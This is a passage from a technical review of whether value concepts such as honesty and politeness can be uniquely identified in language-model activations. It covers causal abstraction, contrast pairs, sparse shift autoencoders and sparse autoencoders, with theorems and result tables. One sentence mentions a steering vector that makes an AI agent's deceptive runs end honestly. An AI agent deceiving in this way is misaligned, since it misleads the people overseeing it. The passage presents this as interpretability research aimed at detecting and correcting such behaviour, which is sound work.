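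In the experiments, the maps were neural networks trained on examples. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items were both matching or both mismatched. With linear maps, accuracy for two of the candidate algorithms fell sharply in the network's third layer, which suggested that their variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, so the variables no longer appeared to be located in particular layers. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

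The researchers then tested whether Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters could predict the recipient's name in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect alignment throughout training.

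Linear maps followed the model's real performance more closely than nonlinear maps did, though they sometimes scored higher than the model. The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in their training data. Both results suggest ways to detect a map that performs the task itself instead of revealing how the network does it. But Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps. Researchers who use only linear maps will miss anything the network stores nonlinearly, but if they allow any map, they will find whatever they are looking for.

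The risk of missing a value because it is stored nonlinearly may be modest. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, although some variables take up several dimensions.

### False features from linear maps

Linear maps can also produce false results. *Parasite Features* shows this with the rule that a verb should be singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman". No competent English model follows this rule, but a model does have one direction that separates male from female subjects and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, and a linear map can join the two.

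The choice of coordinates can make one feature appear to control another. Suppose a network's activation is (g, n), where g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the network produces a plural verb when n is positive. Two sentences with singular subjects, one about a man and one about a woman, have activations (−1, −1) and (1, −1). If we use g and n − g as coordinates instead, these become (−1, 0) and (1, −2). Copying the first coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's gives (1, 0), which is g = 1 and n = 1 in the original coordinates. The network now produces a plural verb, as if gender controlled number. The same change of coordinates would make honesty appear to control refusal if g represented honesty and n represented refusal.

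The researchers proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. In practice, a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates was enough to produce the false agreement rule in Pythia-1b and a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B. The second result is more worrying because the carry variable is a reasonable hypothesis from an established benchmark.

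Llama answered 99.1% of the additions correctly, and still answered 98.8% correctly after the researchers ablated the two dimensions that supposedly held the carry. This is strong evidence that Llama hardly needed those dimensions, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers also moved activations around the plane and recorded the outputs. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In the false cases, the activations for the two groups of inputs were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other.

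*Parasite Features* recounts an earlier dispute about similar results. Makelov and colleagues called them illusions because they relied on directions that have no effect on the rest of the network. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can lie partly along such directions, so relying on them does not make a result false.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Researchers can count the explanations that fit a network if it is small enough. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR first computes "at least one" and "both", then checks that the first holds without the second. Another computes "only the first" and "only the second", then checks whether either holds. The two algorithms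 always give the same answer but use different intermediate concepts, much as the same activations can be described in terms of honesty and politeness or in terms of pleasantness and bluntness.

In one search, the researchers listed the network's circuits, which are parts that can do the whole task alone, and looked for logic gates that matched each neuron in them. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. In the other search, they started with two candidate algorithms and used activation swaps to look for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different locations.

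As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect locations for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such location, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Many of these explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, so the totals overstate how many substantially different explanations there are. The networks were also tiny and mostly learned a single task. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the reduction levelled off after four gates. A language model uses the same activations for a vast number of tasks, which might rule out many rival accounts of its values. But when the researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found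 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Stricter tests and narrower claims

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone can select the right explanation, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation needs only to predict and control the network. Physicists use, without trouble, two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities and make the same predictions.

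Steering tests cannot distinguish two explanations of a value that agree on the prompts tested but differ on others. Steering with v₁ and with v₁ + v₂ gives the same honesty scores, but v₁ + v₂ could make a model too polite to contradict a user in situations the honesty test did not include. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally in their position paper that success on a test justifies trust in other situations only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it but fail in those situations.

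One response is to restrict the maps and accept a coarser answer. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider coordinates grouped into blocks, each standing for one high-level concept. They proved that reversible changes of coordinates within blocks preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks. Reordering the coordinates also preserves them if the researcher tracks which block each coordinate belongs to. Any other reversible change breaks at least one such abstraction. If a researcher had correctly identified a block for morality but not the axes inside it, replacing the whole block with its contents from another text would have a definite meaning, but changing a single coordinate in it would not. The theorem assumes the blocks are already known, so it does not help researchers find them.

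Researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as an intervention on a value. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that intervening on B will leave A unchanged. When Omar's experiment changes both, she replies that he must have intervened on A as well. The paper proves that if interventions are classified by their results in this way, no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the original observations. Someone who steers towards honesty and sees politeness rise could likewise say that the vector did not intervene on honesty alone. Their claim that the two values are separate becomes testable only if they specify beforehand which vector, layer and strength count as an intervention on honesty.

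Joshi and colleagues recommend matching the claim to the kind of evidence. Successful steering with a vector v shows that adding v changes the output under the tested conditions. It does not show that v corresponds to a variable the model normally uses, that v is the only vector with this effect, or that the behaviour depends on v. To support the stronger claim that v is such a variable, they would want v to work on different kinds of text, affect only the intended concept and combine predictably with the model's other computations.

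By this standard, Li and colleagues showed that their vector can make deceptive runs end honestly, but not that it is the agent's representation of honesty. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They blame this partly on authors using words such as "encodes" in different senses.

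The evidence required also depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no detector can work with concepts that are identified only up to a linear mixture and a shift. Steering may need only the correct block of related concepts, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires its individual coordinate. A researcher could therefore have a reliable lie detector and a useful steering vector without identifying honesty separately from politeness.

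## Labels, paired texts and interventions that make recovery possible

To identify honesty separately from politeness, a researcher needs evidence that a mixture of the two could not explain equally well. This evidence can be a record of where each text came from, pairs of texts that differ in only a few values, or texts that people wrote after someone deliberately changed one value. Recovery theorems exist for all three, but their assumptions are often less plausible for values than for pixels or proteins.

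### Texts from several sources

Suppose the researcher knows whether each text comes from court testimony, customer-service chats or a poker forum. The source is then a side variable, known for each activation, that shifts how strongly the values tend to appear. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) proved in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that a side variable can restore identifiability even when the mixing is nonlinear. Their theorem requires the factors to be independent of one another within each source, and the mixing to be reversible and the same in every source. If there are n factors and the distribution of each has k parameters that change with the source, the theorem also requires at least nk + 1 sources whose parameters differ in sufficiently varied ways. A Gaussian with a changing mean and variance has k = 2, so three values would require 7 sources and Schwartz's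 ten would require 21.

These conditions still leave a linear mixture. Khemakhem and colleagues remove it with further conditions that hold in most cases, but not when the factors are Gaussian and only their means shift. The earlier example of two independent Gaussian values rotated by 45 degrees shows why. Suppose that both values have variance 1 in court testimony, but honesty has variance 4 on the poker forum. The rotated coordinates d₁ and d₂ are independent in the testimony but have a correlation of −0.6 on the forum, so the researcher can rule them out. If poker players were only less honest on average, and both variances stayed at 1, the rotated coordinates would be independent in both sources and the researcher could not rule them out.

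*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces many results of this kind to one quantity, the logarithm of the ratio between the factors' probability densities in two sources. Whatever is the same in both sources cancels, and what remains must be the same for any two descriptions that fit the activations. When the variance of honesty changes from 1 to 4, the log-ratio is (3/8)c₁² plus a constant. In the rotated coordinates, the first term becomes (3/16)(d₁ − d₂)², which contains the product d₁d₂. Factors that are independent in both sources cannot produce this product, so the change in variance rules out the rotation. When only the mean of honesty rises, by 1, the log-ratio is c₁ plus a constant. In the rotated coordinates, c₁ becomes (d₁ − d₂)/√2, which contains no product, so this change does not rule out the rotation. The paper also points out that two models can match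 on every source in the data and still differ on a new one.

On artificial data with five factors and 40 settings of the side variable, Khemakhem and colleagues recovered the factors with an average correlation above 0.95, while three methods that ignored the side variable failed. Values are a harder case because the factors must be independent within each setting of the side variable. If that variable is the source of a text, it can account for poker players bluffing more than witnesses do. But honesty and politeness would also have to be unrelated within the customer-service chats, where the politest reply is often slightly untrue. The published paper extended the theorem to discrete data, which would include words, but the researchers withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof.

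### Interventions on one value at a time

Causal representation learning lets the factors influence one another instead of requiring them to be independent. It uses data from interventions to work out both the factors and their influences on each other. These interventions act on the process that produces the texts, whereas steering acts on the network that reads them. A perfect intervention on honesty blocks everything that normally influences it, but still lets it vary at random. A soft intervention only alters those influences.

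*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives a numerical example with two factors, which we can call honesty and politeness. Each unit of politeness lowers honesty by one unit. The honesty direction is (−2, 2) and the politeness direction is (2, −1). There is one collection of ordinary texts and another in which an intervention has cut the variance of politeness from 1 to 0.25. A rival model, in which neither value influences the other, fits the covariances of both collections exactly. It has the same honesty direction, but its politeness direction is (4, −3). This is the true politeness direction minus the honesty direction, so it combines politeness with its usual effect on honesty.

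An intervention on honesty would distinguish the two models. If someone sets honesty at random, with variance 1 and independently of politeness, the first number in the activation will have a variance of 4 + 4 = 8. The rival model predicts at least 16, because its politeness direction alone contributes 4² = 16.

Squires and colleagues proved that, when both the mixing and the factors' influences on one another are linear, ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each factor are enough to recover the factors up to order and scale. If even one of these interventions is missing, a different model can fit the data equally well, as in the example. Soft interventions show only which factors affect which others, directly or indirectly.

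Nonlinear mixing makes the requirements stricter. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) assumes linear influences and recovers the factors up to permutation and scaling from perfect interventions, but only the causal order from imperfect ones. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) assumes no particular formula for the mixing or the influences, and shows that two different perfect interventions on each factor suffice. With only two factors, one intervention on each is enough when combined with ordinary data, barring a finely tuned coincidence between the distributions. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) recovers the causal graph even if the researcher does not know which interventions share a target, although the influences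 cannot then be linear in every environment.

Language models probably have more concepts than there are numbers in h, and most of these theorems exclude that case. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) covers it, showing that one perfect intervention on each factor is still enough to recover the factors if the mixing is linear, the data are non-Gaussian, and the researcher uses higher-order cumulants as well as covariances.

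| Mixing | Relations between the values | Data for n values | Data for ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, reversible | Independent within each source | 2n + 1 sources, with shifting means and variances | 21 sources |
| Linear | Linear influences | Ordinary texts and n perfect interventions | 11 collections |
| Nonlinear, reversible | Any influences without loops | 2n perfect interventions | 20 collections |

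It is hard to see how anyone could carry out even one perfect intervention on a value. An intervention on honesty would have to set how honest each text is at random and leave the rest of the writing process unchanged. Telling a writer to lie probably also changes the tone directly, which would make it an intervention on two values. Squires and colleagues face a similar difficulty in their biological example, where each small molecule is supposed to disrupt a single mechanism in a cell. They do not expect every molecule to be that selective, and suggest filtering out those that are not.

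### Effects on separate parts of the input

*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) identifies concepts in image networks by how they affect the pixels, without side variables or interventions. The concepts can have any distribution and any correlations. In a picture of a bird, a small change in wing colour affects the wing's pixels, and a small change in head colour affects the head's. If no two concepts ever affect the same pixels, a mixture such as "wing colour plus head colour" is easy to recognise because it responds to both groups. The method therefore looks for directions in the activations whose gradients fall on separate pixels. The paper proves that these are the true concept directions up to order and scale, and also gives a version for the weaker condition that the concepts' effects on the image are orthogonal.

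The proof assumes a "faithful encoder", a network that stores every concept linearly and ignores any change in the image that no concept could cause. In experiments that included strongly correlated concepts, the two methods matched the true concepts up to 29% better than competing methods.

Values in text are unlikely to satisfy the condition on the input. Changing "Your essay is weak" to "Your essay has promise" replaces two words, and both politeness and honesty change. The method also depends on tiny changes, and words can't be varied continuously.

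### Pairs that share some values

Pairs of observations are easier to get than perfect interventions. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) considered pairs in which some factors change and others stay the same, without any record of which. For example, between two video frames of a robot arm taken a moment apart, only some of the joints will have moved.

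Their theorem assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that the mixing is smooth and reversible, and that the researcher knows how many factors change in each pair. For every factor, there must also be some chance that it is the only one unchanged in both of two randomly drawn pairs. For example, if the factors are honesty, politeness and fairness, and one changes per pair, then honesty is the only factor unchanged in both a pair where fairness changes and a pair where politeness changes. Under these conditions, each factor can be recovered separately, except that the order of the factors is arbitrary and each may be rescaled, possibly nonlinearly.

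Locatello and colleagues trained over 15,000 models on five image datasets. Each model estimated how many factors had changed between the two images in a pair by treating the coordinates that differed least as unchanged. This method recovered the factors reliably and, unlike the unsupervised methods discussed earlier, did not need labels to identify the good runs.

The proof again assumes independent factors. Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), the source of the earlier definition of h = Ac, also learn from pairs. They allow correlated concepts but require the mixing to be linear.

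### How sparse shift autoencoders remove the mixing

An SSAE works on the difference between the two activations in a pair, where concepts that stay the same cancel out. The SSAE encodes the difference as a list of supposed concept changes and then rebuilds the difference from that list, with a linear map (plus a constant) in each step. Training minimises the rebuilding error while keeping the average number of nonzero entries in the list at or below a limit, β. Each column of the rebuilding matrix is then a candidate steering vector. The theory makes four assumptions:

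1. The network stores concepts linearly, h = Ac.
2. The directions of the concepts that change within pairs are linearly independent. There can therefore be no more of these concepts than there are numbers in h.
3. No fixed weighted sum of the concept changes is zero in every pair.
4. The changes are diverse. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change all the others, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously.

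Proposition 1, the weaker result, uses the first three assumptions and doesn't limit the number of changes. It recovers the concepts only up to an unknown invertible matrix. Proposition 2 adds the fourth assumption and sets β to the true average number of changes per pair. The matrix can then only reorder and rescale the concepts, because any other matrix would increase the average number of nonzero entries.

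For example, suppose honesty and politeness change in a third of the pairs, honesty and fairness in another third, and politeness and fairness in the rest. An alternative description keeps the changes in politeness and fairness but replaces the change in honesty with the sum of the changes in honesty and politeness.

| Values that change in the pair | Nonzero entries, true description | Nonzero entries, rival |
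|---|---|---|
| Honesty and politeness | 2 | 2 |
| Honesty and fairness | 2 | 2 |
| Politeness and fairness | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2.33 |

The rival rebuilds every difference perfectly, but it exceeds the limit of 2 because a change in politeness alone makes two entries nonzero. Two of the three values change in every pair here, so the method does not require pairs that differ in only one value.

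The condition on the sizes of the changes is also necessary in this example. If honesty rose by exactly as much as politeness fell in every pair of the first type, the two changes would sum to zero. The rival would then have 1, 2 and 3 nonzero entries, for an average of 2, the same as the truth.

The method cannot separate two values that always change together. Suppose a third of the pairs change honesty and politeness, a third change only fairness, and a third change all three. The true description of these changes has 2, 1 and 3 nonzero entries respectively. A description that uses the sum and difference of the changes in honesty and politeness has the same number of entries, so more data of this kind would not show which description is correct. The method can still recover fairness separately, because mixing it with either of the other values would add nonzero entries. To separate honesty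 from politeness, the researcher would need some pairs in which honesty changes without politeness and others in which politeness changes without honesty. If only the first kind were added, the method could recover the direction of honesty but not that of politeness.

Nobody knows the correct value of β for real text, or how many concepts vary. Joshi and colleagues gave the list as many entries as the activation has numbers, and limited the sum of the entries' absolute values, which is easier to optimise than a count of nonzero entries. They tested the method on the final layer of two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, and measured the mean correlation between each labelled concept and its best-matching learned coordinate, where 1 is perfect. They compared the method with Gemma Scope, a collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on single activations, and with linear probes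 trained on the labels.

| Data (Gemma-2-2B) | SSAE | Gemma Scope | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts, at most one changing per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The SSAE's advantage is clearest on the two correlated concepts, as the theory predicts. On the data closest to values, it is only slightly ahead of Gemma Scope, and for refusal the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. If these data have labels only for sycophancy, even a high score shows only that some coordinate follows sycophancy, not that the coordinate ignores politeness.

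Joshi and colleagues also found that better-identified vectors generally steered more accurately. A vector for translating English to French, learned from words for occupations, worked on words for household objects, where ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. But when they gave the list more entries than there were varying concepts, steering improved even though identification became much worse.

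### What an ordinary contrast pair returns

Most studies of values use differences in means rather than SSAEs or interventions. If h = Ac, a difference in means equals A times the average change in c. For example, if the paired texts differ on average by 1 in honesty and 0.4 in politeness, the result is a_honesty + 0.4a_politeness. Adding more pairs of the same kind reduces the noise but doesn't change the 0.4. Matching the texts one by one doesn't change the formula, so it helps only if it makes the other entries of c more equal between the two groups of texts.

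A second set of pairs can correct the first if someone measures what changes in both. Suppose that the pairs for politeness differ by 1 in politeness and by 0.3 in honesty. The two differences in means are then

v₁ = a_honesty + 0.4a_politeness,
v₂ = 0.3a_honesty + a_politeness,

and a_honesty = (v₁ − 0.4v₂)/0.88. The researcher could get the figures 0.4 and 0.3 by having people rate every text for both values. Without them, v₁ and v₂ determine only the plane that contains the two directions. With them, the correction still misses any value that nobody rated. If the honest texts are also fairer, some of the fairness direction will remain in the result.

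### Making the pairs cleaner

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, found a large confound in paired texts that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written for Schwartz's ten values. Schwartz defines security as a broad concern with safety and stability, but the texts for it focused on online and financial security. Of the 25 most frequent context words in the texts with the value, 22 were not among the 25 most frequent in the texts without it.

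The ConVA method has GPT-4o write varied texts that express a value, then write a counterpart to each one. The characters in the counterpart act on the opposite value, while the scenario, pronouns and sentence structure change as little as possible. This cut the number of unshared words from 22 to 8. The remaining words included "safe", "secure" and "peace", which express the value itself. ConVA then trains a linear classifier on the activations and steers the model along the classifier's weights, and a hundred pairs per value were enough for this.

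In a test on Llama-2-7b-chat, three human raters judged that ConVA had made the model put the target value first in 79% to 87% of answers, compared with 47% to 52% for an ordinary difference in means and 30% to 43% for prompting. Part of ConVA's advantage comes from the cleaner pairs, since it did worse with the uncontrolled ones. But ConVA also adjusts the strength of steering to each activation and has a gate that switches steering off for questions unrelated to values. Without the gate, the vectors had large side effects, and the model's score on four unrelated subjects from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.476 to 0.272. The gate avoided most of this loss by not using the vectors on such questions, and the score was 0.455.

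Paired texts that share a context can still differ in other values. The words that appeared only in the counterparts for security include "freely" and "unpredictability", so the rewriting apparently replaced security with something like self-direction or stimulation. By the formula above, such pairs would give the security direction minus part of the directions for those values. Steering with the classifier's weights can mix in other values too, because the weights are a readout rather than a direction. When the directions for honesty and politeness are 60 degrees apart, for example, steering along w₁, the exact readout of honesty, raises honesty by 1.33 and lowers politeness by 0.67.

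Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, tried to keep the other values constant too. They used workplace scenarios in which several of 21 organisational values, such as confidentiality and innovation, are relevant at once. The obvious approach, contrasting responses that follow all the relevant values with responses that violate them all, gave nearly the same direction for every value. The average cosine between the 21 directions was between 0.91 and 0.94 in all three models. If every value changes by about the same amount in every pair, the formula gives roughly the same sum of directions for each value.

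VIAS instead generates two responses to the same scenario, one from a prompt that lists all the relevant values and one from a prompt that omits only the target value. A judge model keeps the pair only if the first response complies with the target value, the second does not, and both comply with at least half of the other values. From about 2,965 candidate pairs per model, this filter left 384 for Qwen2.5-7B, 753 for Phi-3.5-mini and 803 for Mistral-7B.

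The table gives the average absolute cosine between the value directions and the effective rank, which measures how many dimensions the directions spread over. The control ratio comes from steering with one value's vector at a time. It divides the average change in compliance with that value by the average absolute change in compliance with the others.

| Model | Cosine, all values contrasted | Cosine, VIAS | Effective rank, before and after | Control ratio, VIAS |
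|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.09 | 1.1, 16.5 | −0.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.2, 16.1 | −0.14 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.94 | 0.45 | 1.1, 3.6 | 0.45 |

The new directions are much less alike, but they do not control the values separately. On average, steering Qwen and Mistral towards a value made them comply with it less. One likely reason is that up to half of the other values can still fail in a surviving pair. The fall in the cosines may also be partly noise. Qwen has only about 18 pairs per value, and averages over so few pairs in thousands of dimensions can be nearly orthogonal by chance. Mittal and colleagues say that isolating the effect of omitting a value still requires comparisons with matched amounts of data.

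The vectors still helped somewhat. When the prompt listed the relevant values, adding steering with a combination of all the VIAS vectors raised the share of scenarios in which the model complied with every relevant value from 67.4% to 69.6% for Qwen, from 72.1% to 75.2% for Mistral and from 60.5% to 72.6% for Phi. Only the gain for Phi was statistically significant.

### What labels can settle

Rating every text for honesty specifies which concept a probe should recover. If that concept is linearly readable and the values vary freely enough in the texts, a probe will recover it, whether or not the model represents it as one unit. For example, someone could rate texts for "tact", defined as honesty plus politeness. In the two-value network, the readout w₁ + w₂ gives this score exactly, so a probe for tact would be as accurate as a probe for honesty.

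Labels are less reliable when two attributes are correlated in the training data. In *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained a small network on points arranged in the shape of a windmill. The network predicted which group of blades a point lay on and, as an easier task, whether the point was near the centre or far out. The two answers matched in 39,600 training points, and an intervention had made them independent in another 400. On new points where the answers matched, the network identified the blade group with 99.97% accuracy. Where they were independent, accuracy fell to 58.56%, because the features for the blade group also encoded distance. Giving the 400 points as much weight as the rest raised this only to 68.65%. An honesty probe could fail in the same way if nearly all the honest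 speakers in its training texts were courteous, and testing it on more texts of that kind would not reveal the problem.

Labels are cheap once another method has separated the factors. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, assume a list of d factors that is already correct up to order and a separate transformation of each entry. They then calculate how many labelled examples it takes to match the entries to named concepts. A sufficient number is

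n = 64K²σ²(p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, p the number of terms in each transformation, E the error that the researcher will accept in the coefficients, δ the accepted probability of failure, and K a constant that depends on the correlations. The number of concepts appears only inside a logarithm. With p = 1 and δ = 0.05, going from 10 concepts to 10,000 little more than doubles the number of labels.

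On a benchmark of images of 3D objects, a linear version of their method matched 49% of the factors wrongly with 10 labels, 34% with 20, 3% with 100 and none with 1,000. The theorem requires the correlation between any two factors to be below 1/14 (about 0.07). Many pairs of values would exceed that limit, but in simulations the method still worked when the correlations were quite high.

Once the representations have been separated into a list, labels can show whether a named value corresponds to one entry or several, which a probe on raw activations cannot do. If the label for honesty matched one entry but the label for tact needed two, tact would be a compound of values that vary separately across the texts. The network's later layers might still use that compound as a unit.

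## Sparsity as a substitute for labels

Labels help only with values that someone has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders use unlabelled activations and instead assume that any one text involves only a few of the many concepts the network can represent. The impossibility theorem for unlabelled data doesn't rule out this approach, because it covers only methods without an inductive bias, and sparsity is such a bias. The method can find a network's values only if the assumption holds for them.

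### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of unit vectors e₁, e₂, …, usually many more of them than there are numbers in the activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers. The autoencoder processes an activation h in three steps:

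1. The encoder gives every entry a score, which is the dot product of h with a learned readout for that entry, plus a constant.
2. The encoder sets most scores to zero. The original design removes the negative ones, and the newer TopK design keeps only the k largest. The resulting list z₁, z₂, … is the code.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + b, where b is the same for every text.

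Training adjusts the readouts, the entries and the constants so that ‖h − ĥ‖² is small on average. The original design adds a penalty λ(z₁ + z₂ + …) to keep the code sparse, whereas TopK fixes the number of active entries. Researchers then read the texts in which an entry is most active and give the entry a name such as "honesty".

The toy network shows why sparsity could single out one dictionary. Honesty has the direction (1, 0) and politeness (0.6, 0.8), and the rival pair, "pleasant to deal with" and "bluntness", has the directions (0.8, 0.4) and (0.2, −0.4). A text with two units of honesty and no politeness has h = (2, 0). The first dictionary needs one entry for it, but the rival needs two, because

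2·(0.8, 0.4) + 2·(0.2, −0.4) = (2, 0).

The same goes for a text that is only polite. If many texts express just one of the two values, the rival dictionary needs more entries on average, and the analyst can reject it without labels. If every text expresses both values, both dictionaries need two entries per text, so the analyst cannot use sparsity to choose between them. The sparse shift autoencoders described earlier apply the same principle to differences between paired texts.

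### When the sparsest description is unique

Sparse autoencoders are a fast version of dictionary learning, an older field with theorems about when such a decomposition is unique. The first condition concerns the angles between entries. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues use the restricted isometry property, which requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Ez‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z, where E is the matrix whose columns are the entries and δ is a small number. In words, any few entries have to be nearly orthogonal to one another.

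This condition makes codes unique. If z and z′ produce the same activation, then E(z − z′) = 0, and the left-hand inequality gives (1 − δ)‖z − z′‖² ≤ 0, so z = z′ when δ is below 1. The difference z − z′ can involve every entry that is active in either code, so the condition has to hold for the union of two combinations of entries.

For two directions at 60 degrees, δ is 0.5. The codes are still unique but less robust, because two codes that both reconstruct an activation to within ε can differ by up to 2.8ε, compared with 2ε for orthogonal directions.

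Real dictionaries have too many entries for their number of dimensions to meet the strictest conditions. An older guarantee, which Bhalla and colleagues apply to groups of k entries, requires every cosine in the dictionary to be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.013 for groups of 40. Nelson and colleagues used 4,096 unit vectors in 768 dimensions, and that many vectors cannot all have cosines below about 0.03. Checking the restricted isometry property for every possible combination of entries isn't feasible, so Nelson and colleagues define an approximate version that has to hold only for unions of two combinations that occur in the data. Two entries can then have a high cosine as long as they never appear in the same union.

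The second condition is that the combination of entries varies from text to text. For any two entries, say honesty and politeness, there must be some chance of drawing two texts that share only honesty, and some chance of drawing one text with honesty and another with politeness that share no entries. Finally, the strengths must vary freely within each combination.

Under these conditions, Nelson and colleagues proved that two autoencoders with low reconstruction error on the same data have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign. The differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. After the paper was accepted, while formalising the proofs in the Lean proof checker with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original assumption about varying strengths was too weak. It required only one sufficiently varied batch of codes,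 but the proof needs such variety within every sizeable subset of the texts. The theorem still holds under the corrected assumption.

The theorem establishes only statistical identifiability, and it covers only texts like those in the training data.

### The same dictionary with different codes

Even a perfectly stable dictionary may not settle what a text expresses. Nelson and colleagues proved that for some dictionaries, any encoder has a rival that rebuilds every activation equally well with different active entries. Their construction puts four entries in one plane, for example (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Then

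1.4·(1, 0) + 1.4·(0, 1) = (1.4, 1.4) = 1·(0.8, 0.6) + 1·(0.6, 0.8).

Both codes use two entries. If the four dictionary entries were called honesty, politeness, candour and tact, one autoencoder would encode this text as honesty and politeness, and the other as candour and tact. Comparing their dictionaries would reveal no difference. The approximate isometry condition rules out this case, because four vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

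Nelson and colleagues changed the standard TopK design in three steps. First, they allowed negative strengths, so one entry can stand for a concept and its opposite. Then they added a penalty for violating the approximate isometry condition. Finally, they replaced the one-pass encoder with one that refines its code five times. The table shows the results for Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 4,096 entries and 40 active at a time. Dictionary similarity is the average cosine between matched entries from two runs. Code overlap is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

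| Version | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| Multi-step encoder added | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that two runs agree on about 23 of the 40 active entries, and an overlap of 0.63 means they agree on about 31. Allowing negative strengths produced the whole gain. The penalty brought the dictionary closer to the isometry condition and helped a separate solver find more consistent codes, but it made the autoencoder's own codes less consistent. The multi-step encoder rebuilt the activations best but was the least stable of the four, although its overlap on artificial data had been 0.997. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimisation.

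### What the encoder loses

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what happens to feature strengths when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They analysed a simplified autoencoder in which each entry is its own readout. When features share dimensions in certain regular patterns, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error, but the code can still give the wrong strengths.

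In one of their examples, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their strengths in a text are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the autoencoder returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which was the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. In another example, the directions are 120 degrees apart, and the autoencoder returns strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 as 0.3, 0 and 0.

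The strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would also produce the activation in the second example, so the network itself has lost some of the information and no method could recover the original list. The encoder is a separate problem, because a better one could at least have found 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which rebuild the activation exactly. Cui and colleagues proved that the simplified autoencoder uniquely recovers all features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where hardly any text has more than one feature and no two features point in similar directions. Few texts about values would meet these conditions, since most would have more than one feature.

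### Training the same autoencoder twice

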